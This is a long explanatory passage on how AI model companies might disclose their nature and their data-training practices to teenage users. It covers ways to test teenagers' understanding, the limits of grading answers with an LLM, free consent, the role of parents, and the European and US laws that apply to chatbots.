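| "You don't have to look after me. You can stop whenever you like." | Yes, whatever is true about feelings. | It relieves her of guilt about leaving. |
| "I'm trained to sound encouraging, so don't take it as proof that your essay is good." | Yes, if the company does train it that way. | It tells her something new and what to do about it. |
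| "I can't make sure you're safe. Please tell someone who can." | Yes. | It is clear, but she may need help thinking of someone. |

The invented sentences mostly describe what follows from the assistant's nature, not the nature itself. This makes them longer, so they won't all fit in a banner. A company could keep a small "AI" label on the screen and use each sentence when it applies, such as the one about encouragement when the young user asks whether her essay is any good.

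It also matters who makes the statement. Van Straten and colleagues had an adult explain the robot, partly because a robot that describes its own lack of self-awareness seems to have some. The same problem arises when an assistant says "I have no feelings." The company can avoid the "I" with a line of fixed text, such as "This assistant is a computer program. It can sound caring to anyone." But a young user who asks the assistant whether it is real should get a direct answer in the chat.

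Suppose a young user writes one evening that she has had a terrible fight with her mother and has nobody to talk to. The assistant could reply, "Reminder: I am an AI and cannot feel human emotion." It could also say, "That sounds like an awful evening. I'm an AI, so I can't be there with you, and I've only heard your side. Is there someone you'd feel okay calling, maybe your aunt or a friend?"

Both replies are true, and both tell her that she is talking to an AI. The second is warm without claiming to feel anything, and it suggests that she contact a person. It resembles a version that Kim and colleagues did not test in their experiment, a warm chatbot that is open about what it is. If she seemed to be in danger, the reply should start with that suggestion and make it more specific, naming a crisis line as well as a relative.

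Reminders at fixed intervals may not come when she needs them. A reminder every three hours, the longest interval New York allows, would miss a 20-minute conversation about her mother. During a long night of messages, it could arrive just after the worst message. It seems safer to give the full explanation at a calm moment, such as the first week of use, and then only the relevant part when she asks, when she seems to feel responsible for the assistant, or when she is relying on it for help it can't give. This is an inference from the arguments on both sides, and it depends on the software recognizing those situations, which it will sometimes fail to do.

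Researchers could test much of this by giving teenagers the same warm assistant with different disclosures. Some would get only the label, some a reminder at fixed intervals, and some the sentences about consequences. The study would run for several weeks, with support available for anyone who became distressed. Ratings of closeness wouldn't be enough to choose between the disclosures, because a teenager can like an assistant and still understand it well. Researchers would also need to ask whether teenagers felt worse after a reminder, whether they felt free to stop, and whether they had told a person about their worries.

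## Testing whether the explanation was understood

A company could follow all of this advice about wording and still end up with a notice that 14-year-olds misunderstand. To find out, it has to ask some of them, and what it learns depends on how it asks. Notice C from the readability comparison is a convenient test case:

"If you say yes, we keep your chats and use them to build new versions of this AI. Workers may read some of them. If you say no, the AI still works."

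### Five ways to ask

| Kind of test | An item for notice C | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | "I understand what happens to my chats if I say yes." (1 to 5) | Her confidence, which isn't part of capacity |
| Recall question | "If you say yes, who might see your chats? (a) Nobody (b) Only the AI (c) Some people the company pays (d) Everyone who uses the AI" | Understanding |
| Teach-back | "Your friend is about to get this screen. Tell her in your own words what happens if she says yes, and what happens if she says no." | Understanding, and sometimes a little reasoning |
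| New case | "Maya says yes on Monday. On Tuesday she asks the AI how to help her brother, whose classmates bully him. Could a person read that?" | Understanding that she can use, which is a step toward appreciation |
| Delayed retest | Two weeks later: "Think of the last thing you asked the AI. What might the company do with it?" | Whether understanding and appreciation have lasted |

Teach-back means asking people to explain the information in their own words and then correcting whatever they got wrong. The girl has no options to choose from, so she can't pass by guessing. She also can't pass by matching words, which is a risk with recall questions and is why option (c) avoids the word "workers".

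But a gap in her account is hard to interpret. If she tells her friend that "they use your chats to make the AI better" and doesn't mention the people who read the chats, she may have missed that part or may not think it matters. The tester has to ask "Could anyone see them?" before counting the omission as a mistake. Soll and colleagues reviewed 19 studies from 2018 or earlier, but none compared teach-back with an ordinary form, so they don't show how well teach-back works with minors.

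The question about Maya makes the girl apply the notice to something it doesn't mention. She might remember that workers may read some chats and still answer no, because she thinks of homework when she reads "chats" or assumes the company doesn't read personal messages.

A delayed retest matters more for an assistant than for most consent forms, because a young user's permission covers chats she hasn't written yet. What she believes when she later writes about her mother matters more than what she believed 30 seconds after reading the notice. Soll and colleagues cite a study of young cancer patients in which about half did not remember, a few months after joining, that their treatment was research. Some may have forgotten and others may never have known, and only testing them both when they joined and months later could distinguish the two. Most of the studies in the review tested children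 immediately. The only one that repeated its test weeks later had two participants, both 3 years old.

None of these items tests reasoning in much depth. To do that, the tester has to ask the girl why she chose as she did and what would have changed her mind. Her ability to express a choice is easy to check by asking which answer she gave after she has tapped one.

Sometimes a reader gets an answer wrong because of a flaw in the notice. If the tester asks whether "yes" covers what the girl wrote yesterday, the girl can't find the answer even by reading carefully, because C doesn't mention old chats. When teenagers disagree about the answer to a question, the writer should check the notice before blaming the readers.

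### Asking about her own chats

The MacCAT-CR, the interview that researchers used with the Dutch patients, offers a model for testing appreciation. *Assessing children’s competence to consent in research by a standardized tool* (Hein, Troost and colleagues, 2012) describes its scoring, which allows up to 6 points for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. The original interview has no pass mark or total score, and a serious deficit in any one of the four can lead a clinician to judge the person not competent. A perfect score for understanding therefore can't make up for a zero in appreciation, a safeguard that a company loses if it adds up all the answers to its quiz.

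For notice C, an interviewer might ask:

- "Think of something you wrote to the AI this week. You don't have to tell me what it was. If you say yes, what could happen to it?"
- "Do you think someone might read one of your chats, or does that only happen to other people? Why?"
- "If you say no, what will be different for you tomorrow?"
- "What would your friends think if you said yes?"

The last question is adapted from one that Hein and colleagues added for children. They asked what the child's parents and friends would think if the child took part or didn't, and the interviewer noted whether the child could name any consequences for daily life or relationships. The question suits chatbots well because teenagers often mention their friends in chats.

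Suppose the interviewer scores the second question from 0 to 2. "They read people's chats" gets 0, unless she connects it to herself when the interviewer asks again. "They could read mine, but there are millions" gets 1, because she sees that hers are included but hasn't thought about what that would mean. "Somebody could read what I wrote about Ella" gets 2, whether she adds "and I'd hate that" or "and I don't care." The score measures whether she sees the connection, so the interviewer shouldn't mark her down for caring less about privacy than he does.

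Hein and colleagues also gave interviewers sample sentences for following up on unclear answers. They replaced the adult version's text cards with pictures because children may have trouble reading and listening at the same time. The interview takes up to 20 minutes, which is too long to do with every user, but a company could interview a few dozen teenagers while it is still writing the notice.

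The product could test understanding on screen by letting a young user pick one of her own chats and then asking her, "If you say yes, could somebody at the company read this one?" She should choose the chat herself, because the software might otherwise display one about a fight with her mother while a friend is looking over her shoulder.

### A comprehension quiz for parents

Ma and colleagues included a comprehension test in a consent process. They asked 293 American parents of children aged 3 to 8 to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app called KidsZone. The parents looked at the app's privacy policy in one of six designs, then answered six multiple-choice questions without being able to look back at it. They needed five correct answers to pass.

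In three of the designs, parents who failed reviewed the material and took the same quiz again, and only those who passed could agree to the policy. In the other three, everyone took the quiz once and could agree whatever they scored. The table adds the results of the retakes to the first attempts:

| Design | Parents | Passed first time | Passed in the end | Found the process a burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
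| Plain text | 46 | 17.4% | no retake | 17.4% |
| Key terms highlighted | 47 | 19.1% | no retake | 19.1% |
| Highlighted, in six timed sections | 49 | 30.6% | no retake | 24.5% |
| Highlighted, with short explanations | 48 | 20.8% | 35.4% | 40.8% |
| Plain text, then a timed slide recap | 48 | 41.7% | 54.2% | 31.2% |
| Highlighted, with explanations, in six timed sections | 55 | 14.5% | 43.6% | 43.6% |

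With the slide recap, 41.7% of parents passed at the first attempt, compared with 17.4% with plain text, but the difference was not significant after Ma and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons (six designs make 15 pairs). Parents in the recap group had also seen the key terms twice, once in the policy and once on the slides, so repetition may have helped them more than the slide format did.

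At the end, 85.4% of all participants agreed that they understood the app's privacy terms, but only 99 of the 293 (34%) had passed the quiz, even counting retakes. The comparison is a little unfair, because by then the software had shown the correct answers to parents whose designs had no retake. But participants' claims about reading are also hard to believe. Only 13 disagreed that they had fully read the policy, which has more than 1,000 words, though the median parent in the plain-text group spent 10 seconds on it.

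Even so, the plain-text group got 52% of the answers right, so common sense must have been enough for some of the questions. The easiest was about how parents can delete their child's data, and one of the wrong options was to clear the browser history. A company should also give its questions to people who haven't seen the notice. If most of them get a question right, it doesn't test whether readers understood the notice.

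The hardest question asked how disputes with the company are settled. Only 32.4% chose the correct answer at the first attempt, which was that somebody outside the courts makes a binding decision. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so if everyone who didn't know the answer guessed at random, only about 10% knew it.

In the designs where anyone could agree, 107 of the 110 parents who failed the quiz (97.3%) agreed, and so did 31 of the 32 who passed. Understanding made no visible difference to the decision, perhaps partly because the decision was hypothetical and the policy contained nothing very alarming.

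Of the 113 parents who retook the quiz, 75 (66.4%) improved their score, but only 29 passed. The questions were the same, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Even in the group that improved most, retakers gave wrong answers to about a fifth of the questions they had got right the first time. Some of their original correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

Also, 914 of the 1,207 people who began the study didn't finish it. Most left near the beginning, so the quiz can't have driven many away, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the people with the least patience for extra steps may be missing from their results.

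We can't use these parents' pass rates to predict how a teenager would do when deciding about her own chats. She might do worse because she has less experience with such terms, or better because notice C has only 32 words.

### When a required question teaches only its answer

Friedman and colleagues (2016) tested required questions on teenagers, in a trial that Soll and colleagues summarize. The researchers asked 568 gay and bisexual boys aged 14 to 17 to take an online survey about their internet behavior. Some boys only read the information about the study, while others also had to answer two or seven questions correctly. After the survey, they all took a test on the study's risks and whether taking part was voluntary. The average score was 63% without required questions, 92.5% with two and 93% with seven.

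A gain of 30 percentage points is much larger than the seven points that questions added to a paper form in one of the format trials, but Soll and colleagues point out that the final test reused questions from the assent process. Suppose the girl is asked, "Can people at the company read your chats?" She taps "No", is told to try again, and taps "Yes". Ten minutes later, she sees the same question and immediately taps "Yes". She may have understood the answer, or she may only remember which button worked. The question about Maya would help distinguish the two, because the girl wouldn't have practiced it.

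Fewer boys completed the assent process when it included questions, which could also have raised the average. If 100 boys read the information and 60 understand it, the rate is 60%. If the questions make 25 of the other 40 give up, 60 of the remaining 75 understand, and the rate rises to 80% even though no boy has learned anything more.

The average can also hide topics that the questions didn't help children understand. In another study in the review, Abramovitch and colleagues described three pieces of research to 177 children aged 7 to 12 and asked some of them questions after each description. Those children understood the purpose and benefits of the research better than the others did, but not its drawbacks. The published report left out the figures, so the size of the effects is unclear. With notice C, a girl might similarly learn that her chats help to build a better AI but miss that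 workers may read them.

### Guessing, pass marks and the number of testers

A child can pass a multiple-choice quiz by luck. If a girl guesses every answer on a quiz with six true-or-false questions, there are 2⁶ = 64 equally likely sets of answers. One set is completely right and six contain a single mistake, so if the pass mark is five, her probability of passing is 7/64, or about 10.9%.

If she guesses on every question, each with four options, her chance of getting all six right is (1/4)⁶, and her chance of getting exactly five right is 6 × (1/4)⁵ × 3/4. Her chance of getting at least five right is therefore 19/4,096, or 0.46%.

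Few people guess everything, though. A girl who knows four of the answers and guesses the other two needs only one lucky guess to pass, so she has a 75% chance of passing with true-or-false questions and a 44% chance with four-option questions. Retakes also help guessers. A second attempt at the true-or-false quiz raises a pure guesser's chance of passing from 10.9% to 20.7%.

A pass mark of five out of six also treats all the questions as equally important. The girl could pass without knowing that workers may read her chats, just as a parent could pass the KidsZone quiz without knowing about the binding decisions. It would be better to choose two or three facts that everyone must get right and test each with both a recall question and a new case.

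However, requiring every answer to be right is a strict standard. *Comprehension of a simplified assent form in a vaccine trial for adolescents* (2013) tested 123 people aged 12 to 17 on a form written in everyday language for a real hepatitis B vaccine study. On average, they got 85.8% of the answers right, but only 69 (56%) got all six right. A company could truthfully report this as "an average score of 86%" or as "almost half the teenagers misunderstood something."

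Luck also affects which teenagers happen to take the test. If 30 of 40 testers pass, the pass rate is 75%, but the next 40 might do better or worse. A 95% Wilson interval is a range of true pass rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of testers and z is 1.96, the ends of the interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

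With p = 0.75 and n = 40, the part before the ± sign is 0.75 + 0.048 = 0.798. The part after it is 1.96 × 0.0727, or about 0.143. Their difference and sum, each divided by 1.096, give an interval from about 60% to 86%.

A company can't use this result to show that at least 70% of 14-year-olds understand notice C. If 300 of 400 testers passed, the interval would run from 71% to 79%, and the company could show this. But the interval only accounts for chance differences between samples. If the company recruited its testers at a science fair, even 400 of them wouldn't show how well other teenagers understand the notice.

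### Letting a model grade teach-back answers

A language model could read every user's teach-back, which no person could do. The evidence on how well models grade such answers comes from schools and universities, and some of it is encouraging. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), models following a detailed marking scheme scored Estonian exam essays about as accurately and consistently as human raters. The study recommends that people remain responsible for the final marks.

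Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, used a task closer to teach-back. Israeli high school students explained in writing why smoking or anemia makes exercise harder. A biology education expert checked each of 304 answers for ten points it should contain. A second expert and several AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, then did the same.

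The second expert agreed closely with the first on answers of every quality. The models did well on answers that were completely right or completely wrong, but much worse on those in between. When an answer contained four to six of the ten points, GPT-4o, after seeing only two sample answers for each point, differed from the expert on an average of three or more points. More samples helped. With the same number of samples, GPT-5.2 did no better than the older GPT-4o, so the newest models may not have solved the problem.

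Suppose the girl's teach-back of notice C is "u save my chats so the ai gets smarter and remembers me". She understands that the company keeps her chats and uses them to improve the AI, but she leaves out the workers and the option to refuse, and she confuses training with memory. A model may well misjudge her answer because it is partly right, but she needs accurate feedback more than someone who got everything right.

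Her style might count against her too. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 60 questions and then made versions with grammar mistakes, informal language or the phrasing of a non-native speaker. They told two models to ignore style when grading the answers. On essay questions, informal language still lowered scores by 1.9 points out of 10 with one model and 1.2 with the other, and non-native phrasing lowered them by 1.35 and 0.9. In math and programming the differences were mostly negligible. An answer about notice C has definite right and wrong parts, so the bias might be smaller than in an essay. The two models are also older and weaker than the best ones now available.

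Models may also require too much detail. In *When LLMs Help – and Hurt – Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), human graders gave a solution the same quality rating 87% of the time, while the model agreed with them only 67% and 63% of the time. The model often required students to spell out steps that the graders had accepted as implied. Similarly, a teenager who tells her friend "they can see it" might expect the friend to know who "they" are.

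A company can't correct these errors by adding a fixed number of points. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement depends on the model, the prompt and the institution. It also cites a study of psychology essays in which the machine marked weak work more leniently than instructors did and strong work more harshly.

The company would therefore need to test its own grader. It could collect a few hundred teach-back answers from teenagers and have two people mark each answer independently, fact by fact. It would then compare the model's marks with theirs, looking separately at partly right answers and at answers with slang, spelling mistakes or second-language phrasing. If the two people often disagree with each other, the marking scheme is the problem.

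Until the model passes such a test, it should only help decide what to explain next. If it finds no mention of the workers in the girl's answer, it can ask, "Could anyone see your chats?" If it has misjudged her answer, she only has to answer one unnecessary question. But if the model decides whether she has given valid permission, a wrong judgment could record that she understood when she didn't. Her teach-back answer is also a chat, so the company shouldn't train on it before she decides.

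Models can also play the reader. *DischargeBench* (2026) had language models explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients, then scored what the patients had understood. A company could use a simulated 14-year-old in the same way to catch bad drafts early. But a simulated reader may be more patient than a real teenager, and may not share real teenagers' mistaken beliefs.

### What a required quiz costs

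Making permission depend on passing a test is called gating. In the three gated designs that Ma and colleagues tested, 84 of 151 parents (56%) had not passed after the retake, so they could not agree. Without a quiz, nearly all of them would probably have agreed. A company could see this result as a disaster or as a useful measure of how little parents had understood from its consent screen.

The exclusion probably affects some groups more than others. Of the parents with a high school education or less, 11.8% passed at the first attempt, compared with 32.1% of those with a graduate degree. The experiment was too small for firm conclusions about these groups, but teenagers who have dyslexia or are reading in a second language could easily have the same disadvantage.

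Studies that ask adolescents comprehension questions handle wrong answers in different ways. *Development and Validation of the Sexual Minority Adolescent Rejection Sensitivity Scale* gave Dutch 14- to 18-year-olds three attempts to answer three questions about the study and excluded anyone who still had a wrong answer. *Youth-Centered Mobile Intervention (Next4You) to Promote Healthy Relationships and Sexual Wellness* describes a planned trial in which participants aged 16 to 19 also get three questions, but a wrong answer brings up a clarifying message. Participants can then agree to take part, decline, or ask to talk to someone from the study, who contacts them within two business days.

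Many studies don't check whether participants understood the explanation. *Missing assent*, a review of 65 HIV studies that included people under 18, found only one that reported using comprehension questions as part of consent.

The harm done by requiring a quiz depends on what a user loses by failing it. If the girl fails a quiz about training, the company can leave training off and she can go back to her essay, having lost very little. If she fails a quiz about the memory feature, she loses a feature she may want, so she should get more help and another chance. Requiring young users to pass a quiz before they can use the assistant at all would exclude weak readers from a tool that might help them read.

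For the training request, two questions are probably enough. If she answers the first one wrong, the product should give a new explanation and then ask about a new case instead of repeating the question. If she gets that wrong too, it can offer her a way to ask a person. Ma and colleagues similarly suggest saving extra review for people who need it, so those who understood the first time can move on.

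### A test plan for an assistant

None of the studies above tested the whole process on teenagers using a chatbot. A company that wanted to do so could follow a plan like this:

1. **Interview teenagers about the draft.** Start with about ten, including some who read poorly or are still learning the language. Let each of them read notice C on a phone, then ask for a teach-back and use the questions about appreciation. Rewrite whatever they misunderstood and repeat the interviews with new people. These interviews can find problems, but ten people are too few to estimate a pass rate.
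2. **Fix the questions and the standard.** Have someone outside the product team write the questions. Drop any that people can answer without seeing the notice. Decide in advance which facts matter most and what result would be good enough.
3. **Compare versions at random.** Give some teenagers the current notice and others the new one. Suppose 60% understand the current notice, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%. With the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about 7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 149 people. The 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. Anyone who gives up still belongs in the count. If 150 people start, 120 finish and 90 pass, the pass rate is 75% of those who finished but only 60% of those who started.
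4. **Report results by age and reading level.** Splitting 149 people into younger and older teenagers, and then into weaker and stronger readers, leaves about 37 in each group. That is even fewer than in the example with 40 testers, so the company should recruit extra people from the groups it worries about most. A good average isn't enough if most of the weaker readers think nobody can see their chats.
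5. **Test again after two weeks.** Use new cases instead of the original questions, and ask what would happen to something the teenager wrote that day. Try to reach everyone who took part, because those who answer a second invitation may be the ones who were paying attention the first time.
6. **Repeat the test after product changes.** A new storage period or a new group of readers changes the correct answers. A redesigned button may change how people read the same words. Even a new model can affect the result without any change to the notice, because some teenagers will ask the assistant what the notice means and may get a different explanation.

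## Free choice, parents and the law

A young user can understand a request and still not choose freely. Suppose the 14-year-old passes every test. She can tell a friend what the company does with chats, she realizes that somebody could read the one about Ella, and she still remembers both two weeks later. She taps "yes" anyway, because the screen is covering her essay and "yes" makes it go away.

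### What a "no" costs

Article 7 of the GDPR addresses this kind of pressure. To judge whether someone consented freely, regulators have to consider whether the company made its service conditional on permission for something the service doesn't need. An assistant can explain photosynthesis without training on the question, so a company that locks her essay until she agrees would struggle to defend her consent in Europe. Recital 42 adds that consent isn't free if a person can't refuse or withdraw it without detriment. (Recitals are the opening paragraphs of an EU law. They explain its rules but don't bind anyone by themselves.)

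For the choice to be fair, everything that can work without a young user's data should keep working when she refuses to share it. If she turns memory off, the assistant won't bring up her chemistry test on Friday, but that follows from her choice and isn't a punishment. If the company also cuts the number of messages she can send each day, it is punishing her for refusing.

Prices can have the same effect. A company might offer a free month to anyone who allows training on their data, or let only paying subscribers turn training off. An adult might reasonably accept those terms. A 14-year-old probably has no bank card, so she would have to ask her parents to pay if she wanted to keep her data out of training.

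### Settings that answer for her

A pre-ticked box counts doing nothing as consent, which Recital 32 of the GDPR rules out. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed, in a case about an online lottery run by Planet49, that a box the user has to untick doesn't produce valid consent. If the company behind the assistant relies on the girl's consent, the training switch therefore has to be off by default.

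Even a fair screen becomes unfair if it keeps coming back. Suppose she wants to refuse, but each time has a 5% chance of tapping "yes" by mistake or just to get rid of the screen. After 20 requests, the chance that she has agreed at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The product stops asking as soon as she agrees, so one careless "yes" overrides all her earlier refusals. A fair product would keep her "no" for as long as it would have kept her "yes", and leave it to her to reopen the question in the settings.

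### Friends, teachers and a chatbot she likes

Other people can make it hard to refuse even if the company doesn't. If the girl's history teacher sets an assignment that requires the assistant, she can't do her homework without accepting the terms. Recital 43 of the GDPR warns against relying on consent where one side has much more power, especially if that side is a public authority, as many schools are. The teacher could offer another version of the assignment, but she would have to ask for it in front of the class. It would be better for the school to choose a product that doesn't train on pupils' chats, so that nobody has to refuse.

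Friends can put pressure on a young user without saying anything. If one of them is looking at her phone when the request appears, saying no may seem fussy, and she has to decide under pressure instead of calmly. She needs to be able to put the question off until she is alone, and the product shouldn't show anyone else what she chose.

When a girl chats with an assistant about her friend Ella, the chat also contains Ella's secrets. However freely the girl agrees, she can't agree for Ella, who never saw the consent screen. The company could at least mention other people on that screen: "Your chats may include things about your friends, and they haven't said yes."

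Attachment to the chatbot creates a different kind of pressure, which comes from the girl's own kindness. If the assistant itself asks at the end of a good conversation, "Can I learn from our chats? It would really help me," refusing would feel rude even though she knows it is a program, much as some users of companion apps felt responsible for their chatbots. The company should ask in its own name, on a plain screen, when she isn't upset. The assistant shouldn't thank her for agreeing or sound disappointed if she refuses.

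### Taking back a "yes"

A month later she changes her mind and turns training off. Article 7 of the GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, but withdrawal doesn't make the company's earlier use of her chats unlawful. The company stops using them for new models, and the models it has already trained stay as they are. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would give minors control over training but explicitly wouldn't require a company to retrain or change a model.

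Regulators can go further when a company never had a right to the data. In a 2022 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to delete data it had collected from children under 13 without their parents' permission, and to destroy any algorithms it had built with that data. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 gives courts a similar power. But these remedies apply when a company breaks the law, so a girl who agreed lawfully and then regretted it couldn't demand them.

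A company can still make a late refusal more effective. It could hold new chats for 30 days before training on them, so that a user who changed her mind within that time could withdraw them before they were used. It could also let the permission expire after a year, and ask again when she turns 18. Recital 65 of the GDPR is a reason to take such steps, because it treats the right to have data erased as especially important for people who consented as children without fully seeing the risks, and they keep that right as adults.

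### Let capable teenagers decide

Adults face most of these pressures too, so they don't settle on their own whether a 14-year-old should decide. One position is that she should, provided she understands the request. She is past the age at which most children in the Dutch study could decide about medical research, arguably a weightier matter, and she knows better than anyone what is in her chats. Article 5 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child gives this position some support. It ties parents' guidance to the child's "evolving capacities", which implies that the guidance should shrink as she grows up.

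Critics can reply that the Dutch children had an adult to explain things and time to think. They can also say that a company that wants a child's data has an interest in concluding that the child is old enough.

Supporters could answer that the company should have to give her a comprehension test before accepting her "yes", and leave training off if she fails. That would deal with most misunderstandings, but it wouldn't help if a friend was looking over her shoulder. She also still wouldn't know what she will think at 20 of something she wrote at 14.

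Much of the disagreement is about how useful on-screen help can be, and researchers have not yet compared it with help from a patient adult.

### Require a parent's permission

One argument for letting parents decide is that adolescents are worse than adults at spotting risks. Parents can also refuse without worrying about what their child's friends will think, and they don't need the assistant to finish an essay. If something goes wrong, they are in a better position to complain to the company or go to court.

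A parent's permission is only useful if the parent understands the terms, and about two-thirds of the American parents who read the KidsZone privacy policy failed a quiz on it. Parents also have their own reasons to agree quickly. For example, a father tired of helping with algebra may tap "yes" as carelessly as his daughter would.

The more serious objection concerns privacy. A parent could decide about training without seeing any chats, but products tend to combine this decision with others by linking the parent's and child's accounts, which may also bring alerts, time limits and control over other settings. A girl who wants one feature may have to accept all of this. If she thinks her mother might find out what she writes, she may stop asking about contraception, or about whether what her stepfather does is normal. Some teenagers would be in danger if a parent learned that they were gay.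 Others live in foster care, or have nobody at home who can handle a request for parental permission.

Defenders of parental permission can reply that parents can't help with a problem they don't know about, and that a chatbot is a poor substitute for an adult in an emergency. That is a good argument for telling a parent about a specific danger, but a weak one for letting parents read ordinary chats. Existing rules partly reflect this difference. Under Recital 38 of the GDPR, preventive or counseling services offered directly to a child shouldn't need a parent's consent. Under the UK Children's Code, a product that lets a parent monitor a child should show the child an obvious sign while it happens.

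### Fix protective defaults

A protective default, such as not training on minors' chats, works even if the girl was tired, her mother was busy or the notice was badly written. Weak readers get the same protection as strong ones. The work also falls on the company, which knows far more about its data practices than any family does.

In the weaker version of this idea, training is off by default but somebody can turn it on, so all the problems of consent return as soon as the company asks for permission. In the stricter version, nobody can turn it on until the user is 18.

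Critics of strict rules mostly worry that young people will lose useful things. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made this argument when he vetoed an earlier chatbot bill, AB 1064, in 2025. In his veto message, which an analysis from the California Legislature quotes, he said the state can't prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them from using it. A less visible drawback of banning training on teenagers' chats is that models may get worse at recognizing how teenagers write, including when they are in trouble. Companies could reduce that problem with research studies in which teenagers and their parents agree to share particular chats.

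The best position probably depends on the feature. For training, the strict default looks strongest, because the girl gains very little from saying yes, can't undo it, and faces pressures that nearly all push her toward agreeing. There is a better case for letting her decide about memory herself, with a parent able to help but not to read her chats, because memory helps her directly and she can see and delete what the product has stored.

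### What European and British law requires

Europe has no single age at which a teenager can consent to the use of her data. Article 8 of the GDPR sets the age for online services at 16 but lets each country lower it to 13. The 14-year-old could consent alone in Sweden (13) or Austria (14), but not in France (15) or Germany (16). Where she is too young, a parent has to give or authorize the consent, and the company has to make reasonable efforts to check that a parent did so. The UK's own version of the GDPR sets the age at 13.

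Article 8 applies only if the company relies on consent. It may instead claim a "legitimate interest" in using the data, but it must weigh that interest against the interests of the person concerned, particularly if that person is a child. The duty to explain applies either way.

These four sets of rules differ in what a company has to do:

| Rule | Does the company have to tell her? | In plain wording? | With evidence that she understood? |
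|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 12 and Recital 58 | Yes, about her data | Yes, in language a child can easily understand | No |
| UK Children's Code | Yes, about her data | Yes, suited to her age | Not from each child, but the company should consider user testing |
| US COPPA rule | Not at 14. For children under 13, the company has to tell the parents. | Yes, for the parents | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, that it is an AI, unless this is obvious | It has to be clear, but the article has no special standard for children | No |

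The UK Children's Code, issued by the country's data protection regulator, covers everyone under 18. It isn't a statute, but the regulator and the courts have to take it into account. Under the code, companies should provide a full privacy notice and also give short explanations when a product starts using a child's data, like the just-in-time messages described earlier. They should also set privacy to high by default and not nudge children into weakening it. A company can decide not to test its explanations with users if it writes down why, so it can follow the code without showing that any particular 14-year-old understood.

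COPPA, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, covers only children under 13, so it doesn't apply to the girl's American account, though it would apply to her 11-year-old brother's. The FTC amended the COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. They now need separate permission from parents before disclosing a child's data to other firms, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC explained that disclosing data so that another firm can train AI isn't integral. Companies also can't keep children's data indefinitely. The rule has long required them to verify that the person giving permission is a parent. One accepted method is to ask questions that only that adult could answer, but this verifies her identity without checking what she has understood.

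Article 50 of the AI Act has applied to chatbots since 2 August 2026. The company has to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when they first interact with it. (A separate duty to mark generated content in a machine-readable way had a later deadline of 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market.) The company is exempt if this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person, but not every 14-year-old fits that description, particularly late at night. Under Recital 132, companies should take account of people who are vulnerable because of their age if the system is meant for them. Article 50 doesn't require the company to mention training.

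### Twelve American states

Much of the newer American law concerns "companion chatbots", but several of these laws can also cover general assistants. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with such laws as of 1 September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, while those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

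All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Most have extra rules for minors, typically against sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for staying online. Connecticut also forbids companies to offer minors any chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions.

The states disagree about how often to repeat the disclosure. According to Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, the intervals for reminders are:

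- every hour for minors in Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii and Washington
- every three hours for minors in Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon, where the reminder is to take a break
- every three hours for users of any age in Colorado, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island

These intervals are untested. California's original law belongs with the three-hour states, but the state is about to drop that rule.

Other counts differ because they define the subject differently. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) also counts twelve states, but includes only laws enacted in 2026. Gluck and Fryc include Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. Since Tobey and colleagues made their count, California and New York have each added a second law, so the number of states is unchanged. More laws may follow. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness*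 (2026) reports that Pennsylvania's House passed a bill in September, which a leading Republican criticized as invasive.

In most of the twelve states, the rules for minors apply only if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes a dispute about such wording. One critic calls it a "technical loophole", because a company could avoid the rules by not finding out. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, also objects, fearing that companies will have to collect more data about everyone to work out who is a child.

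### What California is replacing

California's first law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. If a company knew a user was a minor, it had to tell her she was talking to an AI, remind her every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps against sexually explicit content. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, replaces these provisions with a much longer list. It keeps SB 243's definition (California Legislature, *Companion Chatbots*), which covers chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Eichen and Leong expect this definition to include some general-purpose assistants.

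GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. Companies have to determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child. From 1 July 2027, they also have to assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot. Products that accept children must start with these settings:

- Memory is off.
- Push notifications are off.
- A single session lasts at most one hour.
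- The daily limit is two hours.

Only a parent can change these limits, and only from a linked account. The limits end a session after one hour, so a break reminder set for every three hours would never appear.

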